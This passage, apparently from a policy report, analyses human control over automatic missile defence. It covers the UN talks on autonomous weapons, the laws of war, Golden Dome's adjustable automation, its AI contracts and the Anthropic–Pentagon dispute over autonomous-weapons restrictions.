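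Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Automatic missile defence is therefore unlikely to face new treaty limits before 2028, and may not face them even then.

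### What the law already requires

Existing law has no special rule about automatic fire. The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to it, though customary law binds them to many similar rules. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive purpose does not exempt an interceptor launch from the rules on attacks.

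**Distinction** means directing fire only at military objectives. For an automatic engagement, people have to choose conditions that separate enemy missiles from civilian aircraft in the airspace where the system will operate. Conditions suitable for an empty desert may be unlawful beside an airport. An honest mistake is not necessarily a breach, because people are judged by the information reasonably available to them.

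Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Software can estimate where debris will fall, but it has no natural unit for comparing a life with a military advantage. Commanders can make that comparison in advance for typical cases, but they must repeat it if the traffic or the threat changes.

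**Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator with five seconds can feasibly do very little, but the planners may have had months. Before the Tornado's loss, they could feasibly have narrowed Patriot's criteria to weapons that Iraq was known to have. The duty to cancel presupposes that somebody is watching and can stop the system, so it is the closest thing in existing law to a requirement for a human on the loop.

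**Weapons review** means checking, before a state adopts a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The December draft extends this check to modifications that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. Read strictly, that could require a legal review every time engineers retrain a classifier. Turkey objected to wording borrowed from the Protocol's article on reviews and insisted that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations.

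### A defended city with airliners overhead

These duties are hardest to reconcile above a city. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery detects a track that could be a missile or an airliner. A conventional ballistic missile would kill 20 people on average if it landed. An interceptor destroys whatever it is fired at 90 per cent of the time, and debris from each launch kills 0.2 people on average. The airliner has 200 people aboard. If p is the probability that the track is a missile, firing saves more lives than it costs when

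0.9 × 20 × p > 0.2 + 0.9 × 200 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 91 per cent. Changing only the number of deaths the attack would cause gives very different thresholds.

| Possible attack | Deaths if it gets through | Certainty needed to fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small drone | 1 | 99.6% |
| Conventional ballistic missile | 20 | 91% |
| Nuclear missile | 100,000 | 0.2% |

The last row shows why the law can't be reduced to this sum. A commander who followed it and feared a nuclear attack would fire at a track that was 99 per cent likely to be an airliner. The rule of distinction forbids this because it requires a real basis for believing the target is military, however high the stakes. The Protocol also requires that objects normally used for civilian purposes be presumed civilian when there is doubt. Some people will find this intolerable in the nuclear case, and a government might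 well break the rule. The practical answer is to avoid the choice by closing the airspace early and writing firing conditions that no airliner could meet.

Even a shot at the right target can endanger airliners, because debris falls through their airspace. If a missile breaks up at 15 km, a fragment falling from rest takes about 29 seconds to reach an airliner's cruising height of 11 km, ignoring air resistance. Most fragments would already be moving downwards and could arrive sooner. An airliner covers about 7 km in 29 seconds, and its pilot would need to know which way to turn. Clearing the sky before launch is therefore a better precaution than warning pilots afterwards. Iran failed to clear its airspace before its forces shot down Flight 752.

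The risk to aircraft may still be small enough to accept. If debris from one interception in 100,000 brought down an airliner with 200 people aboard, it would cause 0.002 deaths per interception on average, a hundredth of the hypothetical 0.2 deaths on the ground. Both risks look proportionate if the missile would otherwise kill 20 people, but if it is heading for an empty field, firing would cause 0.2 deaths on average and save no one. Iron Dome's practice of ignoring harmless rockets saves interceptors and is also a legal precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether proportionality protects a force's own civilians as well as the enemy's, though the Protocol refers to civilians without distinguishing between the two.

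### The case for automatic fire

The argument from speed is that some attacks arrive before a person can judge them, and a defence that waits for that judgment will fail. Critics mostly dispute how often this happens, since many drones are slow and airborne radars give more warning. Supporters reply that a crew can't choose which attack it will face and has to be ready for the fastest. That is a good reason to have an automatic mode and practise with it, but a weaker reason to leave it on when the threats are slow, especially on an Aegis ship, whose crew can activate it within seconds.

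Supporters also argue that people object to autonomous weapons because a machine kills someone. Rockets and shells are objects, they say, so destroying them automatically wrongs nobody. But a military that intends to hit only objects may still hit people, as when the Patriot crew in 2003 intended to hit a missile and shot down an aircraft. Supporters can answer that this objection is about poor identification, and that it applies little to defences against mortar shells or ballistic missiles, which no aircraft resembles.

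The most serious argument for automatic fire is that more people die without it. Suppose a defence system stops 95 of every 100 missiles when it fires automatically but 85 when a person must consent, and each missile that gets through kills two people. Automatic fire then saves 20 lives per 100 missiles, or 200 per 1,000. Shooting down one extra airliner with 200 people aboard for every 1,000 missiles would cancel that benefit.

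Opponents can object that nobody knows the real rate of such mistakes, and that killing passengers is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing residents. Supporters reply that a government has a duty to protect its residents. They also argue, rightly, that leaving the automatic mode off is itself a decision with foreseeable deaths. But they still need a believable error rate, and the evidence is poor for defences that operate among airliners. The argument from human error needs the same missing figures.

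### The case against

The Holy See's delegate, quoting Pope Leo XIV, told the August session that moral judgment involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. On this argument, only someone capable of that judgment may decide to kill, so software may not decide to fire at aircraft, which carry people. One objection is that an operator sees only a symbol on a screen, and doesn't recognise anyone either when approving a shot at a supposed missile. The reply is that the operator can still find out whether someone is there, for example by hearing a pilot on the radio. This supports requiring an operator's consent before firing at any track that an aircraft could plausibly produce, if there is time to ask.

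Another objection, made by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death. The programmer may not have intended the attack, the commander may not have been able to predict it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The December draft's answer is that responsibility always stays with states and individuals. A captain who activates a rule knowing it is too broad is responsible for what it does.

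Sparrow's worry is still reasonable in cases like the Tornado's, where the crew obeyed their rules and the RAF board found eight contributory factors. Many people could be held responsible, but each for only a small share. Better records would help investigators divide the blame, so it is regrettable that the UN text no longer includes "traceability".

Critics also argue that supervision can be nominal, as it was for the Patriot crews who had little basis for questioning the system's labels. Supporters can reply that people also exercise control when they set the parameters, and Turkey's delegate stressed that human control need not be constant or direct. But control exercised in advance covers only the situations that planners foresaw. Militaries could measure how much a crew's veto adds by planting false tracks in simulator exercises. If a crew rejects one false track in 20, its supervision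 prevents 5 per cent of those errors.

### Whether accepted defences lower the standard

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, based on a study of 28 air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have left operators with the small but very difficult role of supervising fast decisions that they may not understand well enough to question. In their account, governments came to treat this as normal by building and using such systems, with little public debate about how much control was enough. Because practice influences what people regard as appropriate, Bode and Watts fear that the same limited supervision will become acceptable for other autonomous weapons, including offensive ones.

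The best objection is that people can tell the difference between a gun stopping a missile a mile from a ship and a drone searching a town for targets. The ICRC makes a similar distinction, and accepting the gun does not logically commit anyone to accepting the drone. It is also hard to prove that accepting such guns led governments to accept such drones, because militaries have other reasons for wanting offensive autonomy.

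But Bode and Watts's claim is about how standards develop, so it doesn't depend on logical commitment. The talks give it some support. Several governments wanted established defences left out because they were uncontroversial, although Phalanx has killed people by accident and Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft. Negotiators also dropped the restriction to military objects, which would have helped keep missile defence separate from weapons with a wider range of targets. However, the group rejected a definition based on design purpose, so defensive weapons did not get the blanket exemption that would have best fitted the theory.

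Their argument is a good reason for any future treaty to cover existing defences and permit them under stated conditions. Governments would then have to write down that Phalanx is acceptable because it reaches about a mile and fires at something already heading for the ship. A manufacturer whose weapon searches a wide area for hours could not cite Phalanx as a precedent.

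## Golden Dome: human consent in peacetime, more automation under attack

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The United States wants the first version working in 2028, and new treaty limits on automatic missile defence are unlikely before then. The shield would link existing radars and interceptors with new ones on the ground and in orbit to protect the whole country against drones, cruise missiles, hypersonic missiles and ballistic missiles. Outsiders can at least partly describe the firing rules for Aegis and Patriot, but Golden Dome's planners have published none and are still deciding who will do what.

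MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, says he keeps the design secret to avoid giving adversaries a "heads up". He has described two stages. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first, due by 2028, would mostly connect systems the military already owns. This stage would defend against a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second would add newer technology by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than today's homeland interceptors with some Patriot and THAAD batteries added.

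### How the homeland interceptors fire today

The outline of the procedure for GMD, the system those interceptors belong to, is public. Soldiers control the interceptors from two rooms, one at Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado and one at Fort Greely in Alaska. Each room has a crew of five on duty day and night. In Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles* (2022), their commanders explain that a director and a deputy make the crew's decisions and speak to the authority that can release the weapons. A sensor operator interprets data from radars and satellites, and the other two soldiers handle communications and the interceptors. The Colorado crew normally plans ahead while the Alaska crew fights the current battle, but either can do both jobs if the other drops out.

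The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019) sets out the sequence:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motors, and radars on land and at sea start to track it.
2. Software estimates where the missile will land and alerts the crews if that is inside a defended area.
3. The crews compare the track with criteria set by Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the homeland. If the track meets them, the director asks for permission to fire.
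4. The weapons release authority decides on each threat separately, and an officer at Northern Command's headquarters relays the answer.
5. Two soldiers in the same room switch the system from "weapons hold" to "weapons free". One starts the change and the other confirms it.
6. Software assigns interceptors under a plan prepared beforehand and chooses when to launch them, unless the crew changes the allocation.

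For the homeland interceptors, "weapons free" applies only to the tracks that the release authority has approved, whereas in ordinary air defence it lets a unit fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. The release authority originates with the President.

According to the manual, GMD's fire control "was designed to operate autonomously", and the Army introduced a procedure called management by exception to keep people in charge of it. As a result, a human is in the loop for the decision to fire at a missile, and on the loop for how many interceptors to use and when. The crew also has to decide whether to hold interceptors back in case more missiles follow, because the software counts only the threats it can detect.

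The command arrangements are simpler than in 2019, when the crews belonged to U.S. Strategic Command but fought under U.S. Northern Command. Northern Command took over the crews in October 2023.

These crews have a better remedy for boredom than most, because they train during their shifts. Colonel Joseph Paladino, then their brigade commander, told Breaking Defense that they probably spend the first four or five hours of a 12-hour shift fighting simulated attacks and can switch to real operations within seconds. Training on the live consoles needs care, though. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the American warning system and looked like a Soviet attack.

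All this consultation is possible because the target spends so long in flight. The midcourse phase of an intercontinental missile, when its warhead coasts through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026).

### The few minutes before the motors stop

Trump's order also called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its motors are still burning. At that point the missile is bright and has not yet released its warhead or any decoys. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's study of missile defence, says the boost phase lasts about three minutes, with a range of two to five.

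Interceptors launched from land or sea can rarely reach the missile in the roughly 100 to 200 seconds that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* allows them. Even for North Korea, the easiest case, the paper puts the interception points more than 500 km from possible bases. To cover 500 km in 100 seconds, an interceptor would have to average 5 km/s.

Putting interceptors in orbit brings some of them closer, but each one is over the right place only briefly, so the defence needs a great many. How many depends partly on how long a person takes to decide. An interceptor's reach, r, is its speed multiplied by the time left:

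r = speed × (boost time − detection time − decision time)

If the satellites are spread evenly over a sphere of radius R, the number needed to keep one within reach of any point is roughly the area of the sphere divided by the area that each can cover:

N ≈ 4πR² / πr² = 4(R/r)²

This illustration uses Lamb's boost times and assumes that detection and tracking take 50 seconds and that interceptors average 4 km/s and orbit 500 km up.

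| Boost time | Time left after detection | Satellites needed if software fires at once | Satellites needed if a person takes 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 70 seconds | 2,400 | 7,400 |
| 3 minutes | 130 seconds | 700 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 250 seconds | 190 | 240 |

These are rough figures for one shot at one missile. Overlapping coverage and the time an interceptor takes to accelerate would raise them, while orbits chosen to favour certain latitudes would lower them. Either way, the number of satellites is inversely proportional to the square of an interceptor's remaining reach, so halving the reach quadruples the number. Taking 30 seconds to decide adds about 70 per cent to the constellation for a three-minute boost and triples it for a two-minute one, because the delay uses up a larger share of the shorter time.

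Whether a human consents to firing in the boost phase therefore depends partly on money. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that building and launching a network of space interceptors would cost more than $700 billion, so any pressure to cut the price gives officials a strong reason to shorten the decision time. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, wants a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The figures in the table do not require that speed, since even in the top row a person who took five seconds to decide would raise the number of satellites by about 16 per cent.

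Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reports that two former Trump administration officials, including former research chief Michael Griffin, dismissed boost-phase interception from space as physically and technically impossible. Guetlein thinks the physics works and the open question is whether the interceptors are affordable in large numbers.

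### Too many pairings to approve one by one

In a large attack, the defence must also decide which interceptor should take which missile. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that a space interceptor can fire only once, and that its orbit must bring it within range of a missile while the missile's engine is still burning. They expect that in an attack with hundreds of launches, several interceptors could reach each missile, and a person would not have time to decide on each shot.

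The available pairings also change quickly. A satellite 500 km up moves at about 7.6 km/s, so it travels nearly 230 km while someone reads a screen for 30 seconds. By then the software may need to recommend a different interceptor.

Whether one person could approve every shot depends on the size of the attack. An officer with 30 seconds to decide has 0.3 seconds per missile if 100 are launched, and 7.5 seconds if four are launched, as in one of the American Physical Society's North Korean examples. The officer could reasonably approve engaging all four as a group, and software could then match interceptors to the missiles, much as GMD already does. The case for removing human consent is strongest for a Russian or Chinese attack, which the first stage of Golden Dome is not supposed to handle.

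### A setting from none to fully automated

Guetlein plans to make the amount of automation adjustable. On 14 September 2026 he told an Air and Space Forces Association conference that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military could automate more as the threat accelerated. A month earlier he had said that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He explained that a fight can develop faster than people can follow.

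Contractors have described a similar approach. Defense One (2025) reports that Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" while keeping oversight of firing. Booz Allen later won a contract to work on space interceptors, so it had a commercial interest in the idea.

Guetlein's two remarks do not make clear whether "fully automated" means that a person watches and can stop a shot, as on an Aegis ship in Auto-Special, or that nobody can. The difference may be small in practice when there are only seconds to act during a missile's boost phase. It still matters for the rules, because a supervisor who sees a mistaken first shot could prevent a second.

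It is reasonable to require human consent in peacetime and allow more automation under attack, because an alarm is more likely to be false when an attack is unlikely. Suppose there are 300 space launches a year, roughly the recent worldwide rate, and software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack, giving 0.3 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack in a peaceful year is 1 per cent, about 97 per cent of the system's alarms will be false, and automatic fire would be reckless. In a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of attack within the month, 80 per cent of the same software's alarms would be real. But the system's own sensors can't supply most of the evidence that the world is in crisis, which people get from diplomats, spies and the news.

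### Who changes the setting

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system then takes on or refuses. They also ask what happens if an adversary learns what changes the setting. Guetlein has said only that the "warfighter" would choose, a term that could mean anyone from an operator at a console to a four-star general.

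| Who or what could raise the setting | Advantage | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The President or defence secretary | Can weigh diplomacy and answer for the decision | May be unreachable, or the target of the attack |
| The head of Northern Command | Close to the operators, with staff on duty | May rely on the same faulty picture as they do |
| Software that counts incoming tracks | Needs only seconds | False tracks could switch on automatic fire |

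The first row is a problem for a shield against decapitation, because such a strike targets the people who hold the authority to release interceptors. By the simple formula used earlier for Europe, a ballistic missile fired from a submarine 1,000 km away would arrive in about seven and a half minutes. If only the President could raise the setting, the attack might succeed before he did so. That is a good reason to delegate the authority in advance to someone who is unlikely to be in Washington.

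The third row has the same weakness as a purely automatic defence, though less obviously. If ten false tracks are enough to turn on automatic fire, those tracks become its first targets. The rules could at least require evidence from two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, before software may raise the setting.

Lowering the setting needs a rule too, because a commander who raised it in a crisis may be reluctant to take responsibility for lowering it. An authorisation that expires after an hour unless somebody renews it would largely solve this problem.

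Communications can also fail. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April, Guetlein said that parts of the shield would be able to operate disconnected from the wider network. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether a disconnected battery keeps the last setting it received or goes back to human consent. Keeping an automatic setting preserves the defence but could leave one battery firing automatically after the others have stopped.

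Everyone involved also has to know the current setting, which the Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 apparently did not. Golden Dome will have three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. In October, officials still had to decide which centre would do what and where their work should overlap, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. Joint Task Force Gold, the unit of about 100 people preparing the shield for use, had produced a concept of operations after a planning session in February. Its deputy commander, Colonel Kevin Stonerook, said "there's a lot we still have to figure out", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026).

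### A rocket that is not an attack

Iron Dome does not fire at a rocket that is going to land in a field. GMD's crews likewise wait for an estimate of where a missile will come down. An interceptor in orbit has to act before that evidence exists, because a rocket's range is not fixed while it is still under thrust.

The last seconds of thrust have a large effect on a missile's range. If we ignore air resistance and the height at which the motors stop, a missile that reaches 6 km/s can travel about 5,300 km, and one that reaches 7 km/s about 8,900 km. A missile accelerating at 50 m/s² gains that extra 1 km/s in its last 20 seconds of thrust. For a launch from North Korea, those seconds could determine whether the missile lands in the Pacific, as in a test, or hits Seattle. A rocket that keeps accelerating to nearly 8 km/s may be putting a satellite into orbit, as North Korea did in December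 2012 with the Unha-3, a relative of one of its long-range missiles.

Waiting for a clearer picture therefore uses up the time a space interceptor has to act. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise a related case, a track that looks like both a launch and a debris event. They recommend the approach of Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a warning within seconds of a radar detection. The warning needs no human approval because people wrote the rules in advance and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

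The rehearsal is worth copying, but the comparison makes automatic fire look safer than it is. A false warning sends people to a shelter for ten minutes, whereas a mistaken interception destroys a rocket, possibly with astronauts aboard. Israel could also learn from thousands of real rockets. There has never been an intercontinental missile attack, so Golden Dome's rules would have to rely on tests, space launches and simulations.

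Advance notice would help more than faster software. If governments announced nine in ten of their launches, and the system exempted rockets that matched the declared site, time and direction, the share of correct alarms in the hypothetical crisis would rise from 80 to 98 per cent. The exemption would have to be narrow, and people would have to keep it up to date. Commanders could also allow automatic fire only against missiles launched from certain areas, and require human consent before firing at anything launched from Russia or China.

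A shield's later layers are another reason to hold fire in the boost phase. If a wrongful shot and a successful attack would do equal harm, the threshold for firing is a 50 per cent probability that the launch is an attack. But if later layers would stop four missiles in five, holding fire in the boost phase does only a fifth as much expected harm, and the threshold rises to 83 per cent. This reason is weaker in a big attack, because the later layers would run out of interceptors.

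Even a correct shot can endanger a country that has no part in the war. If an interceptor destroys the missile's motor but leaves the warhead intact, the warhead falls short of its target and may land on that country.

### What it would mean to Russia and China

Shooting down a North Korean satellite launch by mistake would be a serious incident, but shooting down a Russian or Chinese one could look like the start of a war, especially if operators had just raised the automation setting in a crisis. A rival would also have no obvious way to tell what the setting was, so it might put off a routine launch or interpret signs of greater automation as preparation for an American attack.

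*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) argues that space interceptors are a poor choice for American security even without such a mistake, because they would be expensive, Russia and China could easily get round them, and trying to build them would encourage destabilising responses. The usual fear about destabilisation is that a country with a shield might strike first and rely on the shield to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left.

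At the April hearing, Senator Angus King asked why the United States suddenly needed a shield when the threat of retaliation had worked against the Soviet Union for decades. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary for space policy, replied that the country now faces several nuclear-armed rivals with more sophisticated missiles. He said that stability can't depend on leaving American society vulnerable, and that Russia and China object to American defences while building their own. He argued that their real aim is to keep their ability to coerce the United States.

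Berkowitz is right that the objections are self-interested, but self-interested rivals can still build more missiles. His better point is that Golden Dome is also meant for accidental and unauthorised launches, which the threat of retaliation cannot deter. Even a small shield could save a city from such a launch. Full automation would be least needed in this case, because the shield would face only a few missiles.

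Space interceptors figure in both the dispute over stability, which is mostly about how large the shield becomes, and the dispute over automation, which is about how it behaves under attack. They are the part of the shield that most threatens rivals and leaves the least time for human consent. The Pentagon's directive would probably require senior review of a version that fires automatically, since a constellation in orbit is hard to describe as a local defence, but the update Trump ordered in June could change that.

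### What the AI contracts are for

Guetlein says the programme uses AI mainly to combine data from many kinds of sensor. He also expects AI to help choose the best weapon for each threat and assess whether the shot worked. The public contracts and solicitations cover different parts of this work.

| Contract, solicitation or partnership | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command and Control Consortium | Build the network that links sensors to weapons | Guetlein counted 11 companies in April; DefenseScoop reported nine in August |
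| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Turn radar data, images, video and intelligence reports into alerts | Proposals were due by 24 September |
| Space-based interceptor prototypes | Develop interceptors and the software to control them | 12 companies shared awards worth up to $3.2 billion |
| SHIELD | Let the Missile Defense Agency buy many kinds of work over ten years, up to $151 billion | More than 2,400 companies could compete for orders |
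| Northrop Grumman with Camgian; BAE with Scale AI | Add AI to the companies' air and missile defence products | Private partnerships |

The Synthesis Engine, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, comes closest to supplying the evidence for a firing decision. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the engine should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst who must act on it, to a person who supervises, or straight into an automated process.

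A confidence score could be more useful than a simple label, because a commander can demand 99 per cent in peacetime and accept less in a war. But it is useful only if alerts marked 99 per cent are right 99 times in 100, and nobody can check that against real attacks on the United States. In the solicitation, the Pentagon asks for better speed and accuracy than existing systems. If the score is going to affect firing, it should also ask how often the software is wrong when its score is high.

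Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but that no visible award pays for the rule connecting them. They want an independent company to integrate that layer, and firms in their industry would like that work. The tests so far are consistent with the gap they describe. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, as saying that the first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons over longer distances than before. Testing that a link works does not establish whether the system would fire at the right rocket.

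### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" dispute

General-purpose AI models, which can read reports, write code and answer questions, would most plausibly help analysts in such a system. They entered the missile-defence debate through a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. Only one of them, on fully autonomous weapons, concerned missile defence.

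Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable.

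The Pentagon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of their discussions about missile defence. According to a defence official cited by The Washington Post, when they discussed whether Claude could help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in March that the argument had also covered Golden Dome. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular cases, but he rejected that approach because he could not predict every future use.

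If both men described their own positions accurately, Anthropic was willing to permit missile defence and the Pentagon wanted a general permission that did not depend on exceptions. Michael had a practical point, since a military can't renegotiate a contract during an attack. Amodei did too, because a use can be lawful even if the model isn't reliable enough to choose a target. An adjustable system makes the boundary harder to draw, because changing a setting could switch the same software from advising a person to firing without one.

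The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The legal position may have changed since then.

### What is due by 2028

Guetlein aims to have an operational capability in the summer of 2028. The first site, at Fort Story in Virginia, is working, and the programme tested its command network in December 2025 and again in the summer of 2026. Gibson plans larger tests over the following year if Congress funds them.

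Space interceptors have to pass four gates: testing components, building a version that can go into space, showing that it works there, and showing that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Flight tests should start in 2027, and the Space Force wants a demonstration within the wider system in 2028. Guetlein would decide on production only after the fourth gate.

Reports conflict on the outcome of the first gate. In August, Guetlein said that all 12 companies were moving forward, but that he had not seen the results. On 1 December, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control the interceptors, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*. Bloomberg's sources said the three companies had not coped with the first stage. SpaceX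 still has other work on Golden Dome, including some of the system's underlying software.

Funding is the larger threat to the schedule. The administration requested $17.5 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill and only about $400 million through the regular one. In September the Senate majority leader indicated the special bill was unlikely to pass. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, has also said the programme may not have enough money.

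The replacement for today's homeland interceptors will not make its first test flight until 2029, so the 2028 version of Golden Dome will have to stop long-range missiles with the present interceptors. Their crews have time to ask permission for each target. The first difficult choices about automation are more likely to concern Patriot batteries and other short-range defences near American cities, where cruise missiles and drones would be in the same airspace as airliners.
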